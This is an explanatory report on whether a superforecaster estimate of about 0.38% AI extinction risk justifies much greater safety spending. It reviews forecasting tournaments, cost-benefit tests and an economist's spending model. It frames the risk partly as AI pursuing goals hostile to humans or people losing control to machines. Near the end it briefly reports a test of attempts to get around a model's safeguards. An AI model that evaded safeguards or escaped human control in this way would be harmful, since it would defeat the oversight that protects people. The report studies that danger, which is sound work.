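# Does a Sub-1% Chance of AI Extinction Justify Heavy Spending to Reduce It?

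## The 0.4% forecast, the argument built on it, and whether the number can be trusted

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction by a stated date. People who worry about it are mostly thinking of future systems that outperform humans at nearly everything and pursue goals at odds with human survival, or that give someone the means to build a weapon nobody can contain. Estimates range from effectively zero to well over 10%. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38% by 2100, which is at the low end of that range. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years.

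Some writers hold that even a 0.38% chance of extinction justifies spending much more on prevention. They argue that the probability is small but not negligible, that the loss would include at least everyone alive at the time, and that the world has so far spent very little on avoiding it. Multiplying the roughly eight billion people alive by 0.38% gives about 30 million expected deaths. But current spending is so low that it could rise many times over and remain a tiny share of world output, so an argument for spending more than the world does now is not yet an argument for spending a large share of GDP.

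Governments usually assess such proposals with cost-benefit analysis, funding a measure if its expected benefits, in money, exceed its costs. To value lives in money, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so their VSL is $10 million. US policy uses figures between about $7 million and $16.5 million. Analysts also discount later benefits, which matters for a risk that may be decades away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit worth $100 in fifty years counts as about $23 today. Finally, the analysis counts only the risk that a measure removes. A programme that cut the risk from 0.38% to 0.37% would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, whereas eliminating the risk would save about 30 million.

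### The tournament

The 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Over four stages, participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or cut the population below 5,000. That definition leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines.

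Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, and if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to reward the forecasters who predicted it. For the long-run questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The hope is that forecasters with no inside knowledge of the others' biases will do best by working out the right answer and expecting the others to do the same.

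The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts gave 3% by 2100, about eight times as much. The superforecasters' median by 2100 was 2.13% for a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

Months of argument did little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. It also reports that the people best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on that measure, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%.

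Both groups' estimates may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk. The form of the question may also matter. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. One of the Institute's staff thought practised forecasters would be less prone to this. That seems likely, but the effect was nearly a millionfold, and even a much smaller one could far exceed the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

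In surveys around the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, so they seem to have thought AI underfunded relative to other catastrophes. The organisers also asked them to imagine a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risk and to allocate $50 billion from scratch. In their final answers, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Schools and hospitals were not among the options, and the answers do not show whether the forecasters wanted a larger total. The superforecasters also put the extinction risk at 1% by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, arrives by 2070.

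*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in April and May 2023 in which 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks examining their disagreement with 11 concerned experts. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Most of the gap came from differences in long-run expectations and general outlook. One of the best test questions from the project that would resolve by 2030 could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

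### Who drew the spending conclusion

David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, made this argument in a March 2024 comment on the post by Rosenberg and colleagues on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He wrote that a 1-in-1,000 chance of something as bad as extinction is likely worth "some small portion of world GDP", and that spending on AI safety so far is tiny by comparison. He didn't give a percentage, but world GDP is above $100 trillion a year, so even a thousandth of it would be more than $100 billion.

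Mathers conceded that the case for treating the superforecasters as well calibrated on this question was "not all that strong", and he did not claim that the risk is 1 in 1,000. He said that spending on AI safety might look better justified if their forecasts were clearly well calibrated. On his reasoning, a reliable low estimate would support spending better than an unreliable high one, whereas people who want more spending usually defend the high estimates.

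Some sceptics in the follow-up held similar views about how serious a small risk is. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Neither remark includes a proposed budget. The 1% figure is about eight times the group's median for existential catastrophe, but it matches their median for an event that kills more than 60% of people within five years.

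In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the tournament as an attempt to reach consensus estimates of global risks. He asked whether a reader may still disagree with the combined view of experts and superforecasters. One compromise he suggested was to act, as a good citizen, on the outside view, which here means the panel's, while keeping one's own estimate. His suggestion is about deference rather than spending, but anyone who adopts it has a reason to care what 0.38% implies for public budgets, even if their private estimate is 10%.

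### How the forecasts have held up

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Four of the questions were about AI capabilities. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each.

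| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk. The main reason to prefer the 0.38% to the experts' 3% was the superforecasters' track record. These results undercut that reason, but they give no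 particular reason to prefer the 3%.

The conditional forecast allows a rough estimate of what faster progress should do to the number. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225% (lower than their tournament answer), rising to 1% on the assumption of AGI by 2070. That is the "more than fourfold" increase that summaries of the XPT mention. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. If *r* is the risk without AGI by that date, then

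0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × *r*,

which makes *r* about 0.11%. Now keep both conditional risks and change only the chance of AGI. At 50% the overall risk comes to 0.55%, and at 90% to 0.91%. Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, so these are approximations. Still, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 and revised nothing else would arrive at 1%, between two and five times the earlier figures and a long way short of what the concerned experts believe.

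The 1% itself might be higher if AGI arrives early. AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2069 both satisfy the assumption, but an early arrival leaves less time to prepare and more of the century in which things can go wrong. But the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains, and their median for existential catastrophe was still 0.12%. They doubted that AI systems would commonly develop lethal goals, thought it would remain hard to kill everyone, and expected society to respond. Better benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about those beliefs.

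Later evidence on superforecasters is limited but consistent with this picture. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Institute on a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight experts in AI forecasting, published in August 2025. The superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029. Their median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID, was below 0.5%, compared with more than 18% among the experts. When the superforecasters assumed the threefold speed-up, their figures rose only slightly in absolute terms. The full write-up also reports that their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.15%, though this was an intuitive impression rather than a worked-out forecast. METR calls the results only suggestive, and a sample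 of ten is too small to show what superforecasters as a whole now think.

### Are such probabilities fit for policy at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one being forecast. Proposed classes for AI extinction include the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can instead reason from a tested theory. Astronomers have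 never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. That leaves subjective judgement, and forecasters' judgements in the XPT varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph.

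Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not make these guesses trustworthy, because errors about very rare events barely affect forecasters' scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher. Someone could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold and keep an excellent record. Reciprocal scoring does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it matched ordinary scoring in tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, but those tests concerned events with plenty of evidence. Where evidence is scarce, forecasters may converge on a number that others have already published.

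Much of this seems right, and later accuracy results support it. Producing a number is easy. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to a survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the figure in its title is not a measurement of that risk.

The two critics reject the conclusion because they reject the number, but they do not dispute the step from probability to spending. They write that if policymakers believed in even a 1% risk of a catastrophe with billions of lives at stake, the implication would be to raise spending on AI risk "by orders of magnitude" and to consider stopping AI development. They mainly object to a different kind of policy, in which governments restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, on grounds that reasonable people can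 reject. Research grants also need a justification, because they use taxpayers' money, but they don't forbid anyone from doing anything, and the critics themselves favour policies that would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

The usual reply is that unreliable probabilities weaken the case against acting as well as the case for it. One reader, commenting below the essay, asked how it could call the probabilities unknowable and also assert that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The reader added that if policies should make sense when the risk is negligible, they should also make sense when it is high. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, argued that people who refuse to state a probability still act on some implicit model of what is worth worrying about. A government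 that declines to spend has in effect treated the risk as too low to matter. Stating a probability at least lets other people dispute it.

Hickman's best example of numbers beating vague words is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34%, while a headline in *Foreign Policy* said that Russia probably would not invade. By 11 February the forecasters were at 70%, and the invasion came on the 24th. The example is less helpful for judging an extinction forecast, because the Ukraine question resolved within weeks and news arrived daily. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, makes a more modest claim in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He says that superforecasters and experts might both be wrong, but that without a reference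 set of probabilities it is harder to discuss where people disagree.

Doubt about the number can also lower it only so far. Suppose an official is 90% confident that the true risk is 0.01% and gives a 10% chance that the experts' 3% is right. A cost-benefit analysis would use the average of the two, weighted by those probabilities, which is 0.31% and close to the superforecasters' median. Nearly all of that average comes from the view the official thinks is probably wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the 90% and the 10% are guesses too. They are, but the official could ignore the experts only by giving them a weight very near zero, which would also be a confident guess.

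Another of the essay's readers raised a problem that matters more for a budget. Forecasters presumably allow for the precautions they expect people to take. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme because of that forecast. Some of the sceptics' optimism about AI rested on expecting people to take such precautions. The 0.38% is therefore a poor guide to the risk without extra spending, which may be higher.

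The difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.2% is still not worth arguing over, and a proposal that passes at one and fails at the other has very weak support. The case for a cheap measure may not depend on the exact figure, because even at a hundredth of the superforecasters' median, the expected loss is about 300,000 lives.

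## A government cost-benefit test that ignores future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley conclude that the United States spends too little on preventing catastrophes, even if its government counts only the benefits to its own citizens. They use the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

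They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

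Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at under $400 billion over a decade. The items they list add up to about $320 billion, of which nearly $300 billion is for biological threats and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points (pp). Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055pp. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting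 at 7%, the higher of the two rates that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, leaves a benefit of $646 billion, which comfortably exceeds the package's cost.

The 0.1pp figure is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5pp is more realistic. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5pp, its benefits are over 20 times its costs, assuming a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. On the cautious assumptions, it breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06pp.

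The package does less well by the standards used in medicine. American analysts often cite $50,000 as the most that should be spent to gain an extra year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley consider that figure outdated. At $100,000 a year, they value the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk at $412 billion, barely more than the package's cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be half that, and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test unless it cut the risk by more than they assume.

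A package that passes the test may also contain parts that would fail alone. AI accounts for over half of the assumed risk and about 3% of the itemised cost. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. This is about 1/700 of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate, so it would be surprising if competent spending failed the test. But Ord's estimate of 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

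### Why they leave future generations out

Longtermists, who think effects on the long-run future should weigh heavily in present choices, can also count all the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not base policy on that argument. Many citizens reject its premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. The argument would also justify demanding extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that took it seriously might build self-sufficient underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes such as Social Security, and voters would not keep it in office.

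Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists would gain little by asking governments to spend more than this test justifies. The best measures for protecting the far future, including AI safety research, already pass it, and later measures add less because earlier ones have removed part of the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point. The government can also count whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. At $5 per American per year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges in which survivors could rebuild.

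### The superforecasters' figure in the same test

Shulman and Thornley don't use the tournament's 0.38% forecast. This report applies their method to it, but leaves out the five-in-nine factor because extinction would kill everyone.

Removing a 0.38% risk to 330 million Americans would save about 1.25 million lives in expectation, worth $8.8 trillion at $7 million per life. No programme will remove the whole risk, but cutting it by a tenth would be worth about $880 billion before discounting. The discounted value depends on when extinction would otherwise have happened.

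| Years until the benefit | Value of a one-tenth cut at 3% | Value at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $650 billion | $450 billion |
| 25 | $420 billion | $160 billion |
| 50 | $200 billion | $30 billion |
| 75 | $96 billion | $5 billion |

The superforecasters put only 0.03% of risk before 2050, so more than nine-tenths of their 0.38% falls in the second half of the century, and fifty years is a reasonable single delay to assume. With that delay, a $10 billion programme passes at a 3% discount rate if it removes 1/200 of the risk, and at 7% if it removes 1/30. Both reductions seem achievable, though this calculation doesn't show whether safety spending would come close to either.

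A much larger budget, such as 1% of US GDP (roughly $300 billion a year), is harder to justify. At a 7% discount rate, eliminating the entire risk fifty years from now is worth about $300 billion today, so a single year of such spending would equal the whole benefit. At 3%, it would take about seven years. On these figures, the ordinary test can support spending several times what anyone spends now, but it can't easily support a permanent budget of 1% of GDP.

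The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.0001% chance of extinction by 2030 gives a much lower value, 330 American lives in expectation or $2.3 billion. Someone who counted only deaths before 2030 would reject a $10 billion programme even if it removed the whole risk. Counting only those deaths would be a poor way to judge research aimed at the systems of the 2040s, but if the superforecasters are right about the timing, the case for spending depends mainly on the risk after 2030.

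These values are too low for several reasons. The method ignores the 96% of expected deaths that would fall outside the United States, and it ignores disasters short of extinction, which the superforecasters thought more likely. It also holds the VSL at $7 million, although Americans fifty years from now will probably be richer and willing to pay more for safety. But the values also include people who are not alive today, which makes them too high for a test that strictly ignores future generations. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if a catastrophe struck in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years lost would belong to people alive in 2025. In 2076, probably more than half of Americans will be under fifty, and so not yet born today. Leaving them out would reduce the values in the fifty-year row by more than half.

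### A minister's case for using the test anyway

At an annual discount rate of 7%, one life today counts as much as 29 lives fifty years from now. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, questioned discounting lives this way in a May 2026 lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists commonly discount future income at 3% to 5% a year. Leigh thinks this makes sense for income but is poorly suited to the survival of future generations. Applied to lives, a 5% rate implies that Christopher Columbus's life was worth more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today.

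He nevertheless wants to keep cost-benefit analysis. He accepts that nobody can measure the probability of extinction, but thinks that dropping the method would leave governments without a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss. His version adds a survival term to the standard formula for social welfare:

*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*

Here *u*(*c*ₜ) is the well-being that people get from consumption at time *t*, ρ is the discount rate, and *S*ₜ is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers consumption temporarily, whereas extinction makes every later term zero.

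Much of the lecture explains why governments spend so little. If Australia pays to reduce the risk, every other country benefits for free, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Companies can sell more capable AI, but much of the benefit of making it safer goes to rivals and to people not yet born. A politician who prevents a disaster has no visible result to show voters at the next election. These are reasons to expect underspending even if officials agreed about the probability.

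Leigh doesn't propose a budget. He asks governments to consider how a new technology affects both growth and the chance of extinction. He also asks them to take prevention more seriously, govern advanced technologies with more foresight and cooperate internationally, and he wants economists to study survival as carefully as they study efficiency. He says not every remote danger deserves an outsized response. Like Shulman and Thornley, he relies on Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI, and he adds a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%. The lecture therefore gives more support to using the test than to the claim that AI passes it at a risk of 0.38%.

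### What governments pay to prevent other rare disasters

Governments already pay to prevent some unlikely disasters. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for near-Earth asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million, according to AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists. At $7 million per life, spending $300 million a year is worth the cost if it saves an expected 43 American lives a year.

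So a government can spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on a remote danger without being accused of overreacting to small probabilities. But the danger from asteroids is unusually easy to measure. Astronomers can count them, estimate how often each size hits Earth and calculate the orbits of those they find. Smaller ones do hit, and an 18-metre meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general. The work also has a measurable goal. According to the audit, Congress told NASA in 2005 to find and track 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 460 feet (140 metres) across by 2020. Objects of that size can devastate a region but would not end humanity, so much of the budget protects against something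 far more likely than extinction. AI safety research has no comparable catalogue to complete, and nobody can yet say what fraction of the danger a given grant removes.

Pandemics have a historical record. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and they assume pandemics that bad happen about once a century, which is a 1% risk each year. Cutting that risk to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Their biological measures would cost slightly less than that, so most of the package could pass a cost-benefit test without any forecast of an unprecedented event. Yet the United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley say funding to prevent future pandemics has not increased much since. If governments underspend on a danger that has just killed millions of people, their low spending on AI is weak evidence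 that they have examined the risk and found it small. Underspending is not evidence that the risk is large, and AI has no record from which to calculate a figure like the $32 billion.

Spending on AI safety is harder to add up. Shulman and Thornley put it at under $100 million a year worldwide, but they rely on Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, which is surely out of date. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is one funder's total over several years, and only slightly more than NASA requests for planetary defence in a single year. The $10 billion in Shulman and Thornley's package would come to $1 billion a year, about three times the planetary defence budget and roughly 0.003% of US GDP.

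### Whether extinction takes money and attention from present harms

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Several AI ethics scholars think concern about extinction already takes attention and funding from people AI is harming now. In 2023, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that hype like the letter's "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

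In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender cited present harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that companies' talk of extinction misdirects regulators. Bender made a similar complaint in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

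The best evidence on attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

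In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this difference. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, while closer harms such as job losses do raise concern. Extinction therefore seems to compete only weakly with these harms for public attention.

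None of this measures what regulators or donors do, and legislators' time may be scarcer than survey respondents' concern. The little evidence on grants does not suggest that funding for work on AI's present harms collapsed. In August 2023, months after extinction risk became front-page news, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute. Both grants were larger than its previous ones to those groups. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Donors might have given even more if nobody had talked about extinction, but no one has shown whether they would have.

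Loi and colleagues, who work at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also object to the arithmetic. They write that if even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, no present concern can compete. Shulman and Thornley avoid that problem by leaving those people out, but they still face a second objection, that cost-benefit analysis has no good way to count violations of rights. A wrongful arrest kills no one, so a calculation based on the VSL leaves it out, and a ministry that ranked AI programmes by lives saved per dollar would put work to prevent such arrests last. The remedy may be to fund that work for other reasons, and $1 billion a year for AI safety need not come out of the same budget.

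## An economist's model of how much to spend, and whether the money would work

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend in total, rather than whether one programme passes a cost-benefit test. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk, so Jones suspects that a comparable effort could be worthwhile, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. His main results, like Shulman and Thornley's, give no weight to future generations.

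### How the model works

A typical person in the model has an income and divides it between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If humanity survives, the person gets to live out the rest of their life. Spending on safety therefore makes the present a little poorer and the future a little more likely. The best amount is the one at which another dollar of safety adds exactly as much expected well-being as another dollar of consumption, which Jones writes as

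*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the discounted value of the rest of a person's life, as a multiple of their consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is close to zero, even a high risk justifies very little spending.

To get a number, Jones has to assume how the risk responds to money:

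δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

The risk is δ₀ if people spend nothing. Spending can remove at most a share φ of this risk, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending *x* increases. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.

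On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimal share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if the initial risk is 1% but only a fifth of it can be removed. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the initial risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions just as widely. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, typically where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

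These figures come from a draft of March 2025. Jones's slides from that August repeat the simulation results, and the abstract of his published chapter still says that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, though it now places the risk in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which presents a model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies very large spending. Jones asks for less than his model supports. In the slides, he calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was far above current spending.

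### What the model gives at 0.38%

Jones does not apply the model to the superforecasters' estimate, so what follows is this report's own calculation from his equation for optimal spending. With his baseline values, and with the value of a life reduced to 135 years of consumption because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, the equation becomes

e^(6.93*x*) = 4.23 × (1 − *x*)²

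Its solution is *x* = 0.158, which matches his 15.8%. The 4.23 is proportional to the initial risk, so if all of the 0.38% risk came within the next ten years, the 4.23 would drop to 1.61 and the best share would be about 5% of GDP.

But the superforecasters' 0.38% runs to 2100. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.05% a decade, and they expected less than that before 2050. Optimal spending in the model is zero whenever the number on the right is below 1, which happens at any risk under about 0.24% a decade. Jones notes that a risk of 0.1% would give zero spending. At 0.05%, spending would be worthwhile only if the first dollar were at least about five times as effective as he assumes.

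Two of the model's assumptions make that zero less decisive than it looks. Jones's curve is smooth, with no cheap early measures that do far more good per dollar than the rest, though a field that has received little money may well contain some. The model also has only one moment of danger, whereas research done this decade could lower the risk in later decades too. Counting only this decade's 0.05% ignores that benefit.

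Jones's figures also appear to be ten times too high, which is a more serious problem. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP per person, about $86,000, cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $25,000. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than the average dollar, but even at their rate, $86,000 would buy a reduction worth only about $35,000. On those numbers nobody should spend anything, yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Jones's own rough calculation values removing the entire 1% risk at $100,000 per person, which is less than the cost of ten years of spending at that rate.

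The likely cause is a mismatch of units. Jones counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but he compares the cost with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. This explanation also comes from a check made for this report, not from published criticism. If it is right, each of his answers would require a risk ten times as high.

| Optimal spending, share of GDP | Ten-year risk in Jones's version | Ten-year risk if all ten years' costs count |
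|---|---|---|
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| About 5% | 0.38% | 3.8% |
| Zero | Below 0.24% | Below 2.4% |

The corrected model does not support spending 5% of GDP at the superforecasters' figure, even if all of that risk comes in the next decade. If the risk is 0.05% a decade, the first dollar is worth spending only if it is about fifty times as effective as Jones assumes. But Jones is very pessimistic about small budgets. His assumption implies that the first $10 billion removes only about 1/9,000 of the risk. Fifty times that is about 1/180, close to the 1/200 that a $10 billion programme needed to remove to pass the government test at a 3% discount rate.

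Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, questions the value placed on a life instead. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she estimates that American spending on asteroid defence is consistent with valuing each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. She also suggests that the public may be poor at judging small probabilities, in which case the low budget is a mistake and doesn't show what a life is worth. Her figure is more useful for predicting what governments will do than for deciding what they should do.

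### Whether safety research reduces the danger

Jones chose his baseline for effectiveness as an illustration, and in his simulations he varies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

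Researchers can measure narrower effects of safety work. In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a set of filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around one model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. This is good evidence that safety work can fix a specified fault in an existing system, but much weaker evidence that it can reduce the risk of extinction, because the systems people fear do not exist yet and may fail in other ways. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix some faults themselves, so public money might pay for work that would have happened anyway.

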